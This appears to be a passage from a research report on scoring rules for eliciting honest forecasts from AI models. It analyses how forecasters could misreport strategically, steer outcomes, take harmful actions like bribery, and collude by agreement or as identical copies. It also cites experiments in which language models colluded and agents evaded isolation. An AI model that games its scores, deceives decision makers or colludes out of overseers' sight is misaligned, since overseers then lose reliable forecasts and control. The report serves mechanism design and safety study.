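This payment is the same as in one of Hanson's markets, except that the final forecast replaces the outcome. Forecasters earn money for moving the market toward the final forecast and lose money for moving it away. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because too little new information arrives after them.

Srinivasan and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when the reference forecaster knows too little. A market opens at 50%. The first forecaster's private evidence supports a forecast of either 49% or 99%, and the second forecaster, who serves as the reference, has almost no evidence of its own. Suppose the first forecaster's evidence supports 49%. If it reports 49%, the second reports about the same, and the first expects a log score of −0.693 against that report. If it falsely reports 99%, the second believes and repeats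 it, and the first's expected score is −0.055. The false report scores higher because agreement near certainty earns a better log score than agreement near even odds.

The solution is to let enough independent evidence arrive between each forecast and the later one used to score it. In the company example, where each model's evidence is right 80% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula requires six later forecasts. That many guarantees that a model does better by reporting its true belief than by pretending to have found the opposite evidence. To score about 20 models, the organiser would therefore end the market after each forecast with probability 1/26, or about 4%, and pay the last six a flat fee.

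Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under assumptions close to those for ordinary prediction markets. They assume that all forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and care only about their average payment. They also assume that different evidence always leads to different forecasts, and that each forecaster's evidence is independent of the others' given the truth. Finally, each forecaster's evidence must provide at least some minimum amount of information, but never enough to settle the question. AI models trained on the same text may well violate the independence assumption, and each later forecast would then add less evidence than the formula assumes.

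If all forecasters in this market repeat the opening forecast, nobody moves the market, so p equals b and everyone receives zero, which is less than they expect from reporting honestly. An equilibrium in which everyone swaps the meanings of yes and no still exists, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider it less plausible.

Their paper reports no experiment, and they call empirical tests the most important next step. Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a prediction market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took so long that the researchers paid the traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected the outcomes to decide their payments, so the market doesn't show how they would have behaved in a self-resolving market, where they would have expected to be paid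 according to the final prices.

### What the reference forecaster should see

In all these methods, forecasts cannot change the event. In the funding example, however, publishing a forecast of p makes the company's true chance of raising money f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Suppose the organiser publishes forecaster A's report and pays A by comparing it with forecaster B's report, without waiting for the outcome. Whether A gains by influencing the outcome then depends on whether B sees A's forecast before reporting.

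If B sees the forecast and is honest, it reports f(p), which is the true probability. The organiser scores A as if B's report were the true probability, so A receives exactly the score that a lone forecaster would expect from the outcome. Under the Brier rule, A's loss is again 0.3 − 0.1p, so it does best to report 1. Under the log rule, it does best to report about 0.82. Replacing the outcome with B's report removes luck from A's score but doesn't change A's incentive to exaggerate.

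The self-resolving market pays A for improving on the previous forecast, but this doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose readers act on A's forecast and the final forecaster knows this. If the market opens at 50%, the opening forecast scores log 0.5 whatever the final forecast is, so subtracting that score doesn't change A's best report, which is still about 0.82. If the previous forecast isn't 50%, A gains by moving the event's probability away from it. With Brier scores and a previous forecast of 70%, A's best report is 0, which cuts the company's chance to 30%.

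Waiting for more independent evidence before ending the market doesn't help either, because A has really changed the company's chances, and a better-informed final forecaster will measure that change more accurately. The extra evidence only stops A from misleading later forecasters about the company.

If B doesn't see A's forecast, B's report stays the same whatever A publishes. A then gains nothing by changing the outcome and does best by reporting what it expects B to report. But B has to guess what A will publish. If B expects A to publish 1, B reports 0.8. If A foresees this, it also reports 0.8, and the company's true chance becomes 0.7. The two reports match, but both are 10 percentage points too high. They are accurate only if B expects A to publish the fixed point, 0.6.

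The organiser could instead ask B what would happen if nobody read A's forecast. B wouldn't have to guess, but A would then be forecasting a world without its own forecast, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle does.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe a similar choice for events that forecasts can't change. A reference forecaster who sees the first forecaster's report can be misled by it, but using one from a separate market gives the first forecaster a reason to hedge toward what everyone already knows. They show that more evidence shrinks both problems. When forecasts change the event, more evidence about the company solves neither problem, because the final forecaster still either responds to the published forecast or doesn't.

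The organiser can avoid this problem by letting B see A's forecast and paying A only for closeness to B's report. If the penalty is the squared distance, A's payment is −(p − f(p))². This equals A's expected relative score when B answers in secret under Hudson's arrangement, so A's best report is again 0.6.

But Hudson scores B on the actual outcome, which gives B a reason to report f(p). Without an outcome, B needs another reason. If the organiser pays B for closeness to A, B can repeat whatever A said, and every forecast from 0 to 1 then earns both a perfect score. If B receives a flat fee, it has no reason to work out f(p). B must also know enough about the company to disagree with A. In the example of the 49% forecast, the second forecaster would end up close to the first whether the first said 49% or 99%, so closeness would barely distinguish the truth from the lie.

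| What B sees | What the organiser pays A for | A's best report under the Brier rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's forecast | Its score against B's report | 1 | A gains by changing the outcome |
| A's forecast | Closeness to B's report | 0.6 | B needs a separate reason to be honest |
| Nothing | Either | Whatever A expects B to say | Both can misjudge the effect of publication |

A decision maker can avoid the choice by asking about specific actions. If forecasts affect the outcome only through the action taken, the probability of success under each action is the same whatever A reports. B can therefore answer correctly without seeing A's forecast, and the organiser can score A on every action, including those that nobody takes. In Othman and Sandholm's example, scoring both of A's forecasts against honest reports from B gives the same expected totals as Chen and colleagues' method,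 so A lowers its expected score by reporting 0.2 for action 1. The decision maker never has to take a bad action at random to get this result.

This still depends on B being honest. If A and B both report 0.2 for action 1, each scores −0.50 on that action, compared with −0.69 when both are honest. A forecaster that switched to the true 0.5 on its own would lower its score from −0.50 to −0.69, so neither has a reason to switch. Under Hudson's relative scores, by contrast, either could gain by reporting 0.5.

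## When forecasters know different things or can act on the world

Hudson's guarantees assume a rival that knows the true probabilities. Suppose that in the funding example the decision maker publishes A's forecast p, and B, which knows nothing about companies, answers 0.5 to every question. B's Brier loss is then 0.25 whether the company succeeds or fails. Subtracting A's own expected loss, 0.3 − 0.1p, gives A an expected relative score of

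0.25 − (0.3 − 0.1p) = 0.1p − 0.05.

This is 0.01 at the fixed point of 0.6 and 0.05 at a report of 1, so A does best to report 1, as it did when it was the only forecaster. Exaggerating makes A's own forecast wrong by 20 percentage points, but it also raises B's error from 10 points to 30.

A rival with partial knowledge removes much of the distortion. Suppose B gets some fraction of the way from 0.5 to the true probability.

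| How far B gets from 0.5 to the truth | A's best report | Resulting true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Even if B gets only halfway, A's report is about 3 points too high instead of 20. If one model is clearly stronger, the decision maker can therefore have it make the secret second forecast, but the published forecast then comes from the weaker model.

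Unequal knowledge also affects conditional forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of two models that predict how a user will rate films. The models are about equally good, except that one is always certain the user will give *Pulp Fiction* a zero. The other model gains whenever the user watches that film.

For example, suppose the user has a 60% chance of liking *Pulp Fiction* and an 80% chance of liking another film, and watches whichever film gets the most favourable report. Both models correctly report the 80%, but B reports 0 for *Pulp Fiction*. If A is honest, the user watches the other film and both models score zero. If A reports 81% for *Pulp Fiction*, the user watches that instead. A is off by 21 points and B by 60, so A's expected relative score is 0.32, but the user's chance of liking the film falls from 80% to 60%.

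In Hudson's main theorem, B would have corrected its forecast for *Pulp Fiction*, but here it doesn't know that the forecast is wrong. If B is right about the best film, the user loses less than the size of B's error. A has to overstate the worse film enough to overtake the best one, and under the Brier rule A gains from this only if its overstatement is smaller than B's error. That error may concern an action that nobody would take if both forecasters were honest, so a decision maker who tests only the forecasts for sensible actions could miss it.

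### What the choice of action reveals

Two forecasters can also have different evidence without either making a mistake. Suppose the two models assessing a company each have evidence that is right 80% of the time. The decision maker can invest in the company, which succeeds if it is sound, or choose a safe project with a 60% chance of success. The decision maker follows the more favourable report.

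Suppose A's finding is unfavourable, so A believes that the company has a 20% chance. If A reports this, the decision maker invests only if B's finding is favourable and B reports 80%. But then the two findings cancel out and the true chance is 50%. A's forecast for the company counts only in that case, so A does best to report 50%. Reporting its belief of 20% would worsen its score by 0.09 on average each time the decision maker invests.

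Hudson identifies this as the main obstacle to eliciting private information. The score rewards a forecaster for reporting what it believes about an action given that the decision maker chose it, and that choice reveals something about what the other forecasters reported. In the example, the decision maker also chooses badly when the findings conflict, which happens 32% of the time. It chooses a project with a 50% chance of success over the safe project, which has a 60% chance.

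Averaging the reports doesn't solve the problem. Suppose B reports honestly. If A's finding is favourable, the decision maker invests only when B's finding is favourable too, so A does best to report 94%. If A's finding is unfavourable, A again does best to report 50%. When B reports 80%, the average is then 65% and the decision maker invests. If A had reported its true belief of 20%, the average would have been 50% and the decision maker would have chosen the safe project.

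Hudson spent much of a research project looking for a scoring rule and a decision rule that would make forecasters with private information honest, and now doubts that such a pair exists. A theorem by Oesterheld and Conitzer supports this doubt. It applies to games with any number of rounds in which forecasters hold private evidence and the decision maker ends up taking the action that all the evidence together favours. In these games, if a forecaster's evidence could still overturn any decision, that forecaster's score must never fall when the outcome gets better. Relative scores add up to zero, so if the theorem applies to every forecaster, such scores can satisfy it only by ignoring the outcome.

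Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that real evidence is rarely so unrestricted, because experts can usually rule out absurd claims. Relative scores may therefore still work for narrower kinds of private information, though nobody has shown which kinds.

Paying experts with shares in the result works. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's schemes, each expert submits its own evidence, along with a recommendation and an expected utility for every combination of evidence the others might submit. The decision maker looks up what each expert recommends given the others' actual evidence, follows the majority and pays each expert according to the utility of the outcome. Honesty is an equilibrium however the evidence is distributed, as long as everyone has the same prior beliefs. But with ten experts and two possible findings each, every expert must cover 512 combinations of the other nine's evidence.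 The payments also give each expert a stake in how the decision maker judges the result, which relative scores were meant to avoid.

### Forecasting in several rounds

The forecasters could instead share what they know by forecasting repeatedly. Hudson conjectures that if they start from the same prior beliefs and receive private evidence, some scoring rule and decision rule will make their repeated public forecasts converge on the belief that best combines all the evidence. The conjecture is modeled on Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which implies that two honest reasoners with the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly keep disagreeing. In the company example with conflicting findings, A would first say 20% and B 80%. Each could then infer the other's finding, and both would say 50%.

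Agreement doesn't guarantee that the forecasters have combined their evidence. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, two forecasters each see a different coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Both forecasters will honestly say 50% in every round, although together they know the answer. The conjecture therefore needs an assumption that rules out such cases. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, assume that different evidence always leads to different forecasts.

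Hudson thinks strategic misreporting is the main difficulty in settling the conjecture. A forecaster may mislead its rivals in an early round and gain from their mistakes later. Suppose the decision maker scores only the last round, when both models answer simultaneously. A's finding is unfavourable and B's is favourable, but A opens with 80%. B concludes that both findings were favourable and moves to 94%, while A switches to the correct 50%. The decision maker follows B's report and invests, giving A an expected relative score of 0.19. If B's finding had also been unfavourable, the bluff would have raised B's forecast only to 50%, the decision maker would have chosen the safe project, and A would have lost nothing. Once B expects bluffs, it has reason to ignore A's opening forecast, and if it does, it learns nothing from the first round.

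Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) describe the same tactic in prediction markets, where a trader can hide its beliefs early and profit by correcting the price later.

Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture by October 2026. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem allows any number of rounds, so extra rounds cannot fix relative scores when the evidence is unrestricted. Markets resemble repeated public forecasts, but *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) says that prices need not converge to shared beliefs, let alone pool information efficiently. It describes simulated markets on the order in which three genes activate each other. The final price always matched the correct probability when all the information was public, but the results were volatile when each expert's information was private and reached the others only through prices. This may be because the experts would need very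 complex calculations to recover each other's information from the price.

The experts could avoid these calculations by publishing their evidence directly. Relative scores discourage this, because an expert lowers its own score when the evidence it shares improves a rival's forecast.

### Making the forecasters more alike

If unequal knowledge causes the trouble, the decision maker can try to remove the inequality by having two copies of one model compete, as Hudson suggests. Neither copy can then look for actions that it understands better than the other does, so Hudson considers differences in information less of a concern when both forecasters are in the same model. The method works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed, even though the two forecasts will be identical.

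Copies also share their mistakes. If both are wrongly certain that the user will hate *Pulp Fiction*, the user never watches it and nobody discovers the error. Neither copy gains from the mistake, so the decision maker is safe from deliberate steering but may still miss the best film.

One reader of Hudson and Treutlein's proposal suggested giving the copies slightly different inputs. If the model sees 1,000 of the user's past ratings, the developer could randomly alter ten of them, separately for each copy. The forecasts would differ, but neither copy would have a predictable advantage. The developer could also add random changes inside the network. Hudson replied that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the forecast, and that a model that anticipates this may distort its report. Different inputs also bring back a smaller version of the private information problem, because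 the decision maker's choice reveals something about what the other copy saw.

Hudson tested random changes of this kind in a small simulation and found that they did not lead to dishonesty. This result is limited evidence about forecasters with unequal knowledge, because random differences average out over many questions, while the model in the film example is wrong about the same film every time.

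The third proposal is to train two models together and rely on competition to keep them evenly matched. The film example gives some reason for optimism. Each time A steers the user to *Pulp Fiction*, B receives a rating that contradicts its forecast, and training corrects B, which removes the advantage A was exploiting. However, this requires repeated choices. If a government decides only once whether to build a dam, there is no second observation for the weaker model to learn from.

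Hudson accepts that the models may start far apart and that nobody knows how small the gap must be. Hudson adds that for models of similar ability, it may not be worth guessing where a rival will do worse, because the guess is hard and the gain is small. Hudson regards this as a stopgap and doesn't expect it to hold for very powerful models.

### When a forecaster can make its own forecast come true

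So far, this report has assumed that forecasters influence the world only through their reports. An AI model that can also send messages, spend money or run code has other ways to influence it. Suppose everyone expects Bob to beat Alice in an election. A forecaster could predict a win for Alice and then bribe Bob to withdraw.

Relative scores can increase the gain from this. Say Alice has a 10% chance and B reports 10%. If A reports 100% and the bribe makes her victory certain, A's relative score is 0.9² = 0.81. A lone forecaster would gain only 0.09 from the same bribe, because its expected Brier loss would fall from 0.09 to zero. It could gain just as much by making Bob's victory certain, but A's relative score would then be only 0.01. A forecaster that can act gains most by causing an event that its rivals consider unlikely. The log rule increases the reward further. If B gives an event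 a probability of 0.1% and A makes it happen, A scores 6.9, and this score grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero.

The earlier cancellation fails here because A knows about the bribe and B doesn't. If B could foresee the bribe, it would also report 100% and A would gain nothing. But to foresee it, B would have to predict A's hidden plans as well as the election. Hudson answers that a predictive model can, by default, only predict. Whether this holds depends on how the developer deploys the model, since the scoring rule doesn't enforce it.

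Economists have studied the same problem among human traders. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) works out how much traders inside a firm will manipulate the outcome and how this affects prices. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He) analyses two traders who can both influence the event at different costs, for instance by working hard on a project or neglecting it. A trader has no reason to tamper if doing so costs more than the market pays, so an organiser can keep human traders honest with small stakes. Small stakes offer less protection against a model trained to raise its score, unless the training also penalises tampering.

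Such actions can take little effort. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out a list of words that prediction market users had bet would come up. He was not known to have bet himself, but he decided the outcome in a few seconds. The following month, US federal prosecutors charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that gamblers would win bets on them. Both pleaded not guilty.

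A forecaster may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires it. Suppose she hires the hall if the forecast is at least 50%, the true chance of rain is 42%, and the kickback is worth 0.01 on the scale of the Brier score. Reporting 50% instead of 42% worsens the forecaster's expected score by only 0.0064, which is less than the kickback is worth, so the forecaster benefits from lying.

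Boutilier proposes compensating forecasters for what they would lose by being honest. If the mayor offsets the kickback by paying the forecaster 0.01 whenever she chooses the park, the forecaster no longer cares which venue she picks. She has to know what the kickback is worth, but a small error does limited harm. If she underestimates it by 0.0025, the forecaster can profit only from lies of up to 5 percentage points. If the forecaster is an AI model, she would need to know what it values and how strongly, which is hard to establish.

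### Paying forecasters so that none gains from harm

A decision maker that can't prevent forecasters from acting can try to choose payments that don't reward harmful actions. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls mechanisms with such payments principal-aligned. It warns that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a firm's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. In its model, as Boutilier explains, experts care only about their payment, and after reporting they can act to change the probabilities. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that, unlike a decision maker who uses the forecasts to choose an action, the organiser in this model only observes what happens and pays the experts.

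With two outcomes, the requirement is that a forecaster never scores better if the worse outcome happens, whatever it has reported. The ordinary Brier rule violates this. A forecaster that gives a product launch a 10% chance of success loses 0.81 if the launch succeeds and 0.01 if it fails, so it has a reason to sabotage the launch. Adding a bonus of 1 for success solves the problem. The forecaster then receives 0.19 for a success and −0.01 for a failure. Its best report doesn't change, because the bonus doesn't depend on what it reported.

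Such bonuses become expensive with many forecasters. Shi and colleagues prove that a principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters can, in the worst case, cost on the order of n times as much as one without this protection. For example, in an ordinary market with Brier scores, the traders' payments largely cancel, so a market that opens at 50% costs the organiser at most 0.25 in total, however many traders take part. But a trader who lowers the price profits if the project fails. To prevent this, the organiser must offer each trader a success bonus large enough for the most pessimistic report that trader could make. If the price is 50% when a trader arrives, that bonus is 1, so ten such traders could cost the organiser 10 in bonuses if the project succeeds.

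Shi and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about what the organiser wants and for limits on what forecasters can do, and find a similar overpayment.

Relative scores cannot be principal-aligned without a bonus, because they add up to zero and some forecaster gains whenever the project fails. A decision maker could add a bonus, but it would have to specify which outcomes it considers good, and the forecasters would have a reason to make a failure look like a success.

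## Coordination by agreement

Forecasters that can communicate may agree on what to report. Sometimes a few of them can raise their own scores this way while lowering the others'. All of them may also report the same dishonest forecast. This doesn't lower their scores when they are scored relative to each other, and it can determine what the decision maker does.

### Profiting from an outsider

Suppose three forecasters receive relative Brier scores for an event that none of them can influence. A believes the event has a probability of 0.2, B believes 0.8 and C believes 0.5. A and B agree to both report 0.5.

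| Reports of A and B | Event | A's relative score | B's relative score | C's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | Happens | −0.495 | 0.405 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | Does not happen | 0.405 | −0.495 | 0.09 |
| Both 0.5 | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agreement raises the pair's total by 0.09 at C's expense, whatever the outcome. Under plain Brier scores, the pair would gain 0.18 at the decision maker's expense. Relative scores halve the gain because A and B are also scored against each other, so an improvement in one's forecast lowers the other's score.

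*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) calls this kind of riskless gain "arbitrage" and proves that when an event has two outcomes, forecasters who disagree can find such a gain under any strictly proper rule. The same is true of relative scores if at least one forecaster stays outside the agreement. Under the Brier rule, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so forecasters who believed 0.4 and 0.6 would gain only a ninth as much. Forecasters who hold the same beliefs gain nothing, so the problem does not arise in Hudson's main theorem, where everyone knows the true probabilities.

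With many forecasters, a coalition's total gain under relative scores is largest when about half of them join. A larger coalition has more disagreement to hide, but there are fewer outsiders from whom it can gain points.

The decision maker in the example sees three reports of 0.5 and may conclude that the forecasters agree. It can't give more weight to the forecaster it trusts more, or learn from the outcome whether A's or B's belief was closer. It also can't be sure of the pair's average belief, because A and B gain from any shared report between about 0.42 and 0.58. Chun and Shachter note one harmless case, in which the decision maker uses only the average forecast and the coalition reports its own average under the Brier rule.

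A and B also need a way to share the gain. Each thinks the other is badly wrong, so each expects a relative score of 0.225 if both report honestly, but zero if both report 0.5. They can fix this with a side payment, where A pays B 0.45 if the event happens and B pays A 0.45 if it doesn't. Each then expects to do 0.045 better than with honest reports. Two AI models that can't transfer money or reward to each other can't make this deal.

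An intermediary can take the gain without the forecasters' knowledge. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each forecaster the score its own forecast would have earned, and submits the same report for all of them. The portal profits whenever the forecasters disagree, even with no information of its own about the event. A service that queries several AI models and submits their average under each model's name could profit in the same way.

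### Scoring rules that rule out riskless gains

With only two forecasters, relative scores rule out arbitrage because the two scores always sum to zero. Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper mechanism could rule it out for larger groups.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found a payment rule that prevents arbitrage by colluding forecasters if every report stays at least a minimum distance from 0 and 1. Each forecaster's payment depends on everyone's reports, so that a coalition's total payment for a given outcome depends only on the sum of its members' reports and on the outsiders' reports. A coalition that raises its sum loses money if the event doesn't happen, and one that lowers it loses money if the event happens.

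However, the payments are impractical. They grow as a power k of the reports' combined distance from even odds, and the proof requires k to exceed (n + 2)/(2ε), where n is the number of forecasters and ε is the minimum distance allowed between a reported probability and 0 or 1. For five forecasters limited to probabilities between 10% and 90%, k must exceed 35, and payments can exceed 10¹³. With Metaculus's limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, k would have to exceed 3,500. The organiser can scale all the payments down, but then forecasters whose reports average near 50% earn almost the same whatever they report.

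Freeman and colleagues also propose giving every forecaster the score of the median report. A coalition that moves the median does worse under at least one outcome, and no forecaster can gain by lying on its own. But a forecaster whose report can't affect the median has no reason to be careful, and accurate forecasters score no higher than inaccurate ones.

The median rule also brings back the incentive to influence the outcome. In the funding example, if the decision maker publishes the median, every forecaster receives the score that a lone forecaster would have received for reporting that median, so they all do best if the median is 1.

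*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) solved the problem for any number of forecasters without limiting their reports. With three forecasters, each receives the Brier score of its own report, minus four times the Brier score of the average of the other two reports, plus a constant α times the average probability the other two gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score here runs from −1 to 1. For an event with two outcomes, α must be negative or at least 16.

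This rule has the same difficulty with influence. If all three forecasters are honest and the true probability is q, each expects a payment of

(α − 3)(1 − 2q(1 − q)).

The payment would be independent of q only if α were 3, which the rule doesn't allow. When α is 16 or more, the forecasters earn more from predictable events, and when α is negative, they earn more from uncertain ones. In Othman and Sandholm's example with α = 16, each forecaster would expect a payment of 6.5 if the decision maker took action 1 and 8.1 if it took action 2. This is consistent with Hudson's uniqueness theorem for relative scores. A decision maker with three or more forecasters therefore has to choose which incentive to remove, and influence over the outcome usually matters more than a small transfer between forecasters.

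Forecasters can still expect to profit from lying even when riskless gains are ruled out. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that when all forecasters believe an event has a 50% chance, each expects to gain if they all report that it is certain. With three forecasters, each gains 1.5 on average.

### A lie that costs the group nothing

Under relative scores, the forecasters would neither gain nor lose from that joint lie, because identical reports always score zero. Edwards (2024) notes this in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* for forecasters who share the same belief, and adds that any one of them could gain by telling the truth.

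Any interest the forecasters share in the outcome can then determine what they report. Suppose the decision maker in the two-action example follows the most favourable report, and each of two forecasters would gain v, measured on the scale of the log score, if the decision maker took the worse action, action 2. A forecaster acting alone would have to overrate action 2, which lowers its score by 0.131, so it would do this only if v were greater than 0.131. If the forecasters instead agree to report 0.2 for action 1, the false report doesn't lower their scores, so even a tiny v makes the agreement worthwhile.

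The forecasters still have to trust each other, since either could raise its score by 0.223 by telling the truth about action 1. If v is greater than 0.223, neither wants to, because it would lose more from the change of action than it gained in score. If v is smaller, they need another reason to keep the agreement.

The decision maker can make breaking the agreement more attractive by multiplying all the scores by ten. This adds no expense when scores are relative, but it helps only if the forecasters' stake in the outcome doesn't grow with the scores.

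### What holds an agreement together

If the forecasters meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for breaking the agreement. Suppose v is 0.01, the same decision keeps recurring, and the forecasters never cooperate again after one of them tells the truth. A forecaster that tells the truth gains 0.223 once but loses 0.01 in that decision and every later one. Both forecasters therefore keep lying if they expect at least 23 such decisions, including the current one. If they know which decision is the last, each will tell the truth in that one. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the decision before it, and so on back to the first.

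The decision maker can therefore avoid pairing the same forecasters more than once, or draw new rivals for every question. It can also make it harder for forecasters to punish one who breaks the agreement. If there are only two forecasters, each can tell that the other broke the agreement when the decision maker chooses action 1. If there are three or more, the decision maker can keep individual reports and scores secret so that the others won't know who broke it.

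Forecasters that meet only once can use money instead. Each could leave a deposit of more than 0.223 with a third party, who gives it to the other forecaster if the depositor breaks the agreement. They lose nothing if both keep the agreement. The third party has to see the reports to know who broke it, so keeping the reports secret makes this harder too. An AI model without money could offer a favour on a later question, which is another reason to pair models only once.

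A forecaster can also gain another's trust by committing in advance to how it will report. Two AI models could let each other inspect the code that will produce their reports, or have a single program submit both reports. To prevent this, the decision maker can collect each report directly and give no model access to another's settings.

Forecasters cannot negotiate any of these arrangements without a shared channel, although copies of the same model may coordinate without communicating. But isolating forecasters also prevents discussion, which often improves their forecasts. Freeman and colleagues note that forecasting projects sometimes put people into small groups for this reason, and that these groups also give members an opportunity to collude.

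Isolation can also fail. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board before and during an attack on the company Hugging Face.

If one company owns all the forecasters and receives their scores, it can coordinate them without any need for trust. Its total score is always zero, so it gains nothing from accuracy, and any interest it has in the outcome determines the reports. Owning most of the forecasters has nearly the same effect. When one forecaster overrates action 2, it loses 0.131, and its rivals gain the same amount in total. A company that owns nine of ten forecasters recovers eight ninths of that loss through its other eight, so its net loss is only about 0.015. The decision maker can prevent this by accepting only one forecast per owner.

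An outside forecaster with no interest in the outcome gives the decision maker more protection. Suppose A and B report 0.2 for action 1, and the outsider, C, reports the true 0.5. The decision maker follows the most favourable report and takes action 1. C gains 0.223, while A and B lose 0.11 each.

A and B could still get action 2 chosen if one of them overrated it, but this would lower their combined score by about 0.066. Without C they could lie without lowering their score, whereas now lying is worthwhile only if their combined interest in action 2 is greater than that loss. This requires C to know the true probability for action 1, and if the decision maker averages the reports instead, one honest outsider may not be enough to change the choice. A and B can also profit at an outsider's expense when they disagree.

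### Experiments with language models

Whether AI models would make and keep such agreements is an empirical question. Several experiments have tested whether language models collude in auctions, games and shared tasks, but none of them involved forecasting.

Collusion was most clearly profitable in a simulated auction described in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*. The three buyers and three sellers were all language models, and each model's goal was to maximise its profit over eight rounds. The models could send each other messages, but their instructions didn't suggest what to say or mention coordination. Sellers often agreed on minimum prices, and some took turns winning the best trades.

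The model o3 then read the logs and rated how illegal each tested model's conduct was, on a scale of up to 10. Grok 4 was rated at least 7 in 75% of games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and Grok 3 Beta in 19%. When sellers couldn't message each other, some models colluded by making deals with individual buyers instead.

These percentages are rough. The post doesn't give the number of games, and o3 was itself one of the models tested, with a share of 51%. The instructions may also have encouraged collusion by telling each model that it was solely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks.

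The sellers' agreements came at the buyers' expense, much as the agreement between A and B came at C's. Two forecasters scored against each other have no buyer to exploit, so the results don't show that they would agree on a shared lie. The sellers also had a reason to keep their promises because there were eight rounds, and forecasters making a single forecast wouldn't have that reason.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied whether models accept a chance to collude when they can refuse. They had four models play either a bluffing card game or a game about managing a shared resource. They offered one model a private message channel or a strategic hint, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. If the model accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became available only if the partner accepted too.

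Ten of the twelve models tested accepted both tools, the channel and the hint, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hint 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. A decision maker therefore can't assume that a model that refuses an openly unfair deal would refuse the same deal in neutral terms. But a model that accepts a neutral offer may not realise that the tool harms anyone.

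Many of the proposed alliances never formed. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused, so only 3% of its offers led to an alliance. This somewhat supports using forecasters from different developers, because one model that reliably refuses can block an agreement that needs its consent.

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested the models without the instruction to maximise survival and points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models responded as before. Training a forecaster to raise its score gives it a similar goal, so the results with the instruction may be the better guide to how it would behave.

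Zeng and Rudzicz tested only four small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on how they used the tools during play. The partners coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead, but the games rewarded cooperation with a partner. Under relative scores, a forecaster gains more by exposing its partner's lie.

Some models collude even when their task is to cooperate with the whole group. In *COLOSSEUM* (2026), Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues had teams of models divide up work such as software tickets or hospital patient transfers, and gave two members of each team a private channel. Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude without being told to pursue a separate goal.

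Nakamura and colleagues compared the models' actions with the best result for the team, and separately had a language model judge their messages. The two measures sometimes gave different results. Models planned to collude but often chose actions that weren't collusive, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A decision maker could therefore raise false alarms by monitoring only the forecasters' messages, or miss a failed attempt by monitoring only their reports.

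A decision maker who uses relative scores would benefit if forecasters broke such plans. The experiment can't show how often they would, because its tasks had no equivalent of the 0.223 that a forecaster gains by telling the truth while its partner lies.

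## Coordination without any communication

Forecasters can report the same falsehood without communicating. Two copies of one model may each predict that the other will make the same choice. Different models may choose the same obvious answer, or make the same mistake because they were trained on the same text.

### Copies that expect to choose alike

Suppose the two forecasters in Othman and Sandholm's example are copies of one model, and the decision maker follows the most favourable report. Action 1 is the better action. If a copy takes the other's honest report as fixed, reporting 0.2 for action 1 instead of the true 0.5 lowers its relative score by 0.223 on average. But it may reason that the other copy, with the same training and the same question, will report whatever it reports. Its relative score is then zero for every report, so it has no incentive to be honest.

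A copy that follows causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects, so it treats the other copy's report as fixed. If it follows evidential decision theory instead, it evaluates a choice by what it should expect given that it makes that choice, and its own lie is strong evidence that the other copy is lying too.

Evidential reasoning alone doesn't give a copy a reason to lie, since both copies score zero whether they both lie or both tell the truth. But it removes the penalty for lying, so even a slight interest in the outcome can determine what a copy reports. Forecasters that collude by agreement need trust, repeated dealings or a deposit to stop each other from telling the truth. Copies that reason evidentially need none of these, because neither expects to be the only one telling the truth.

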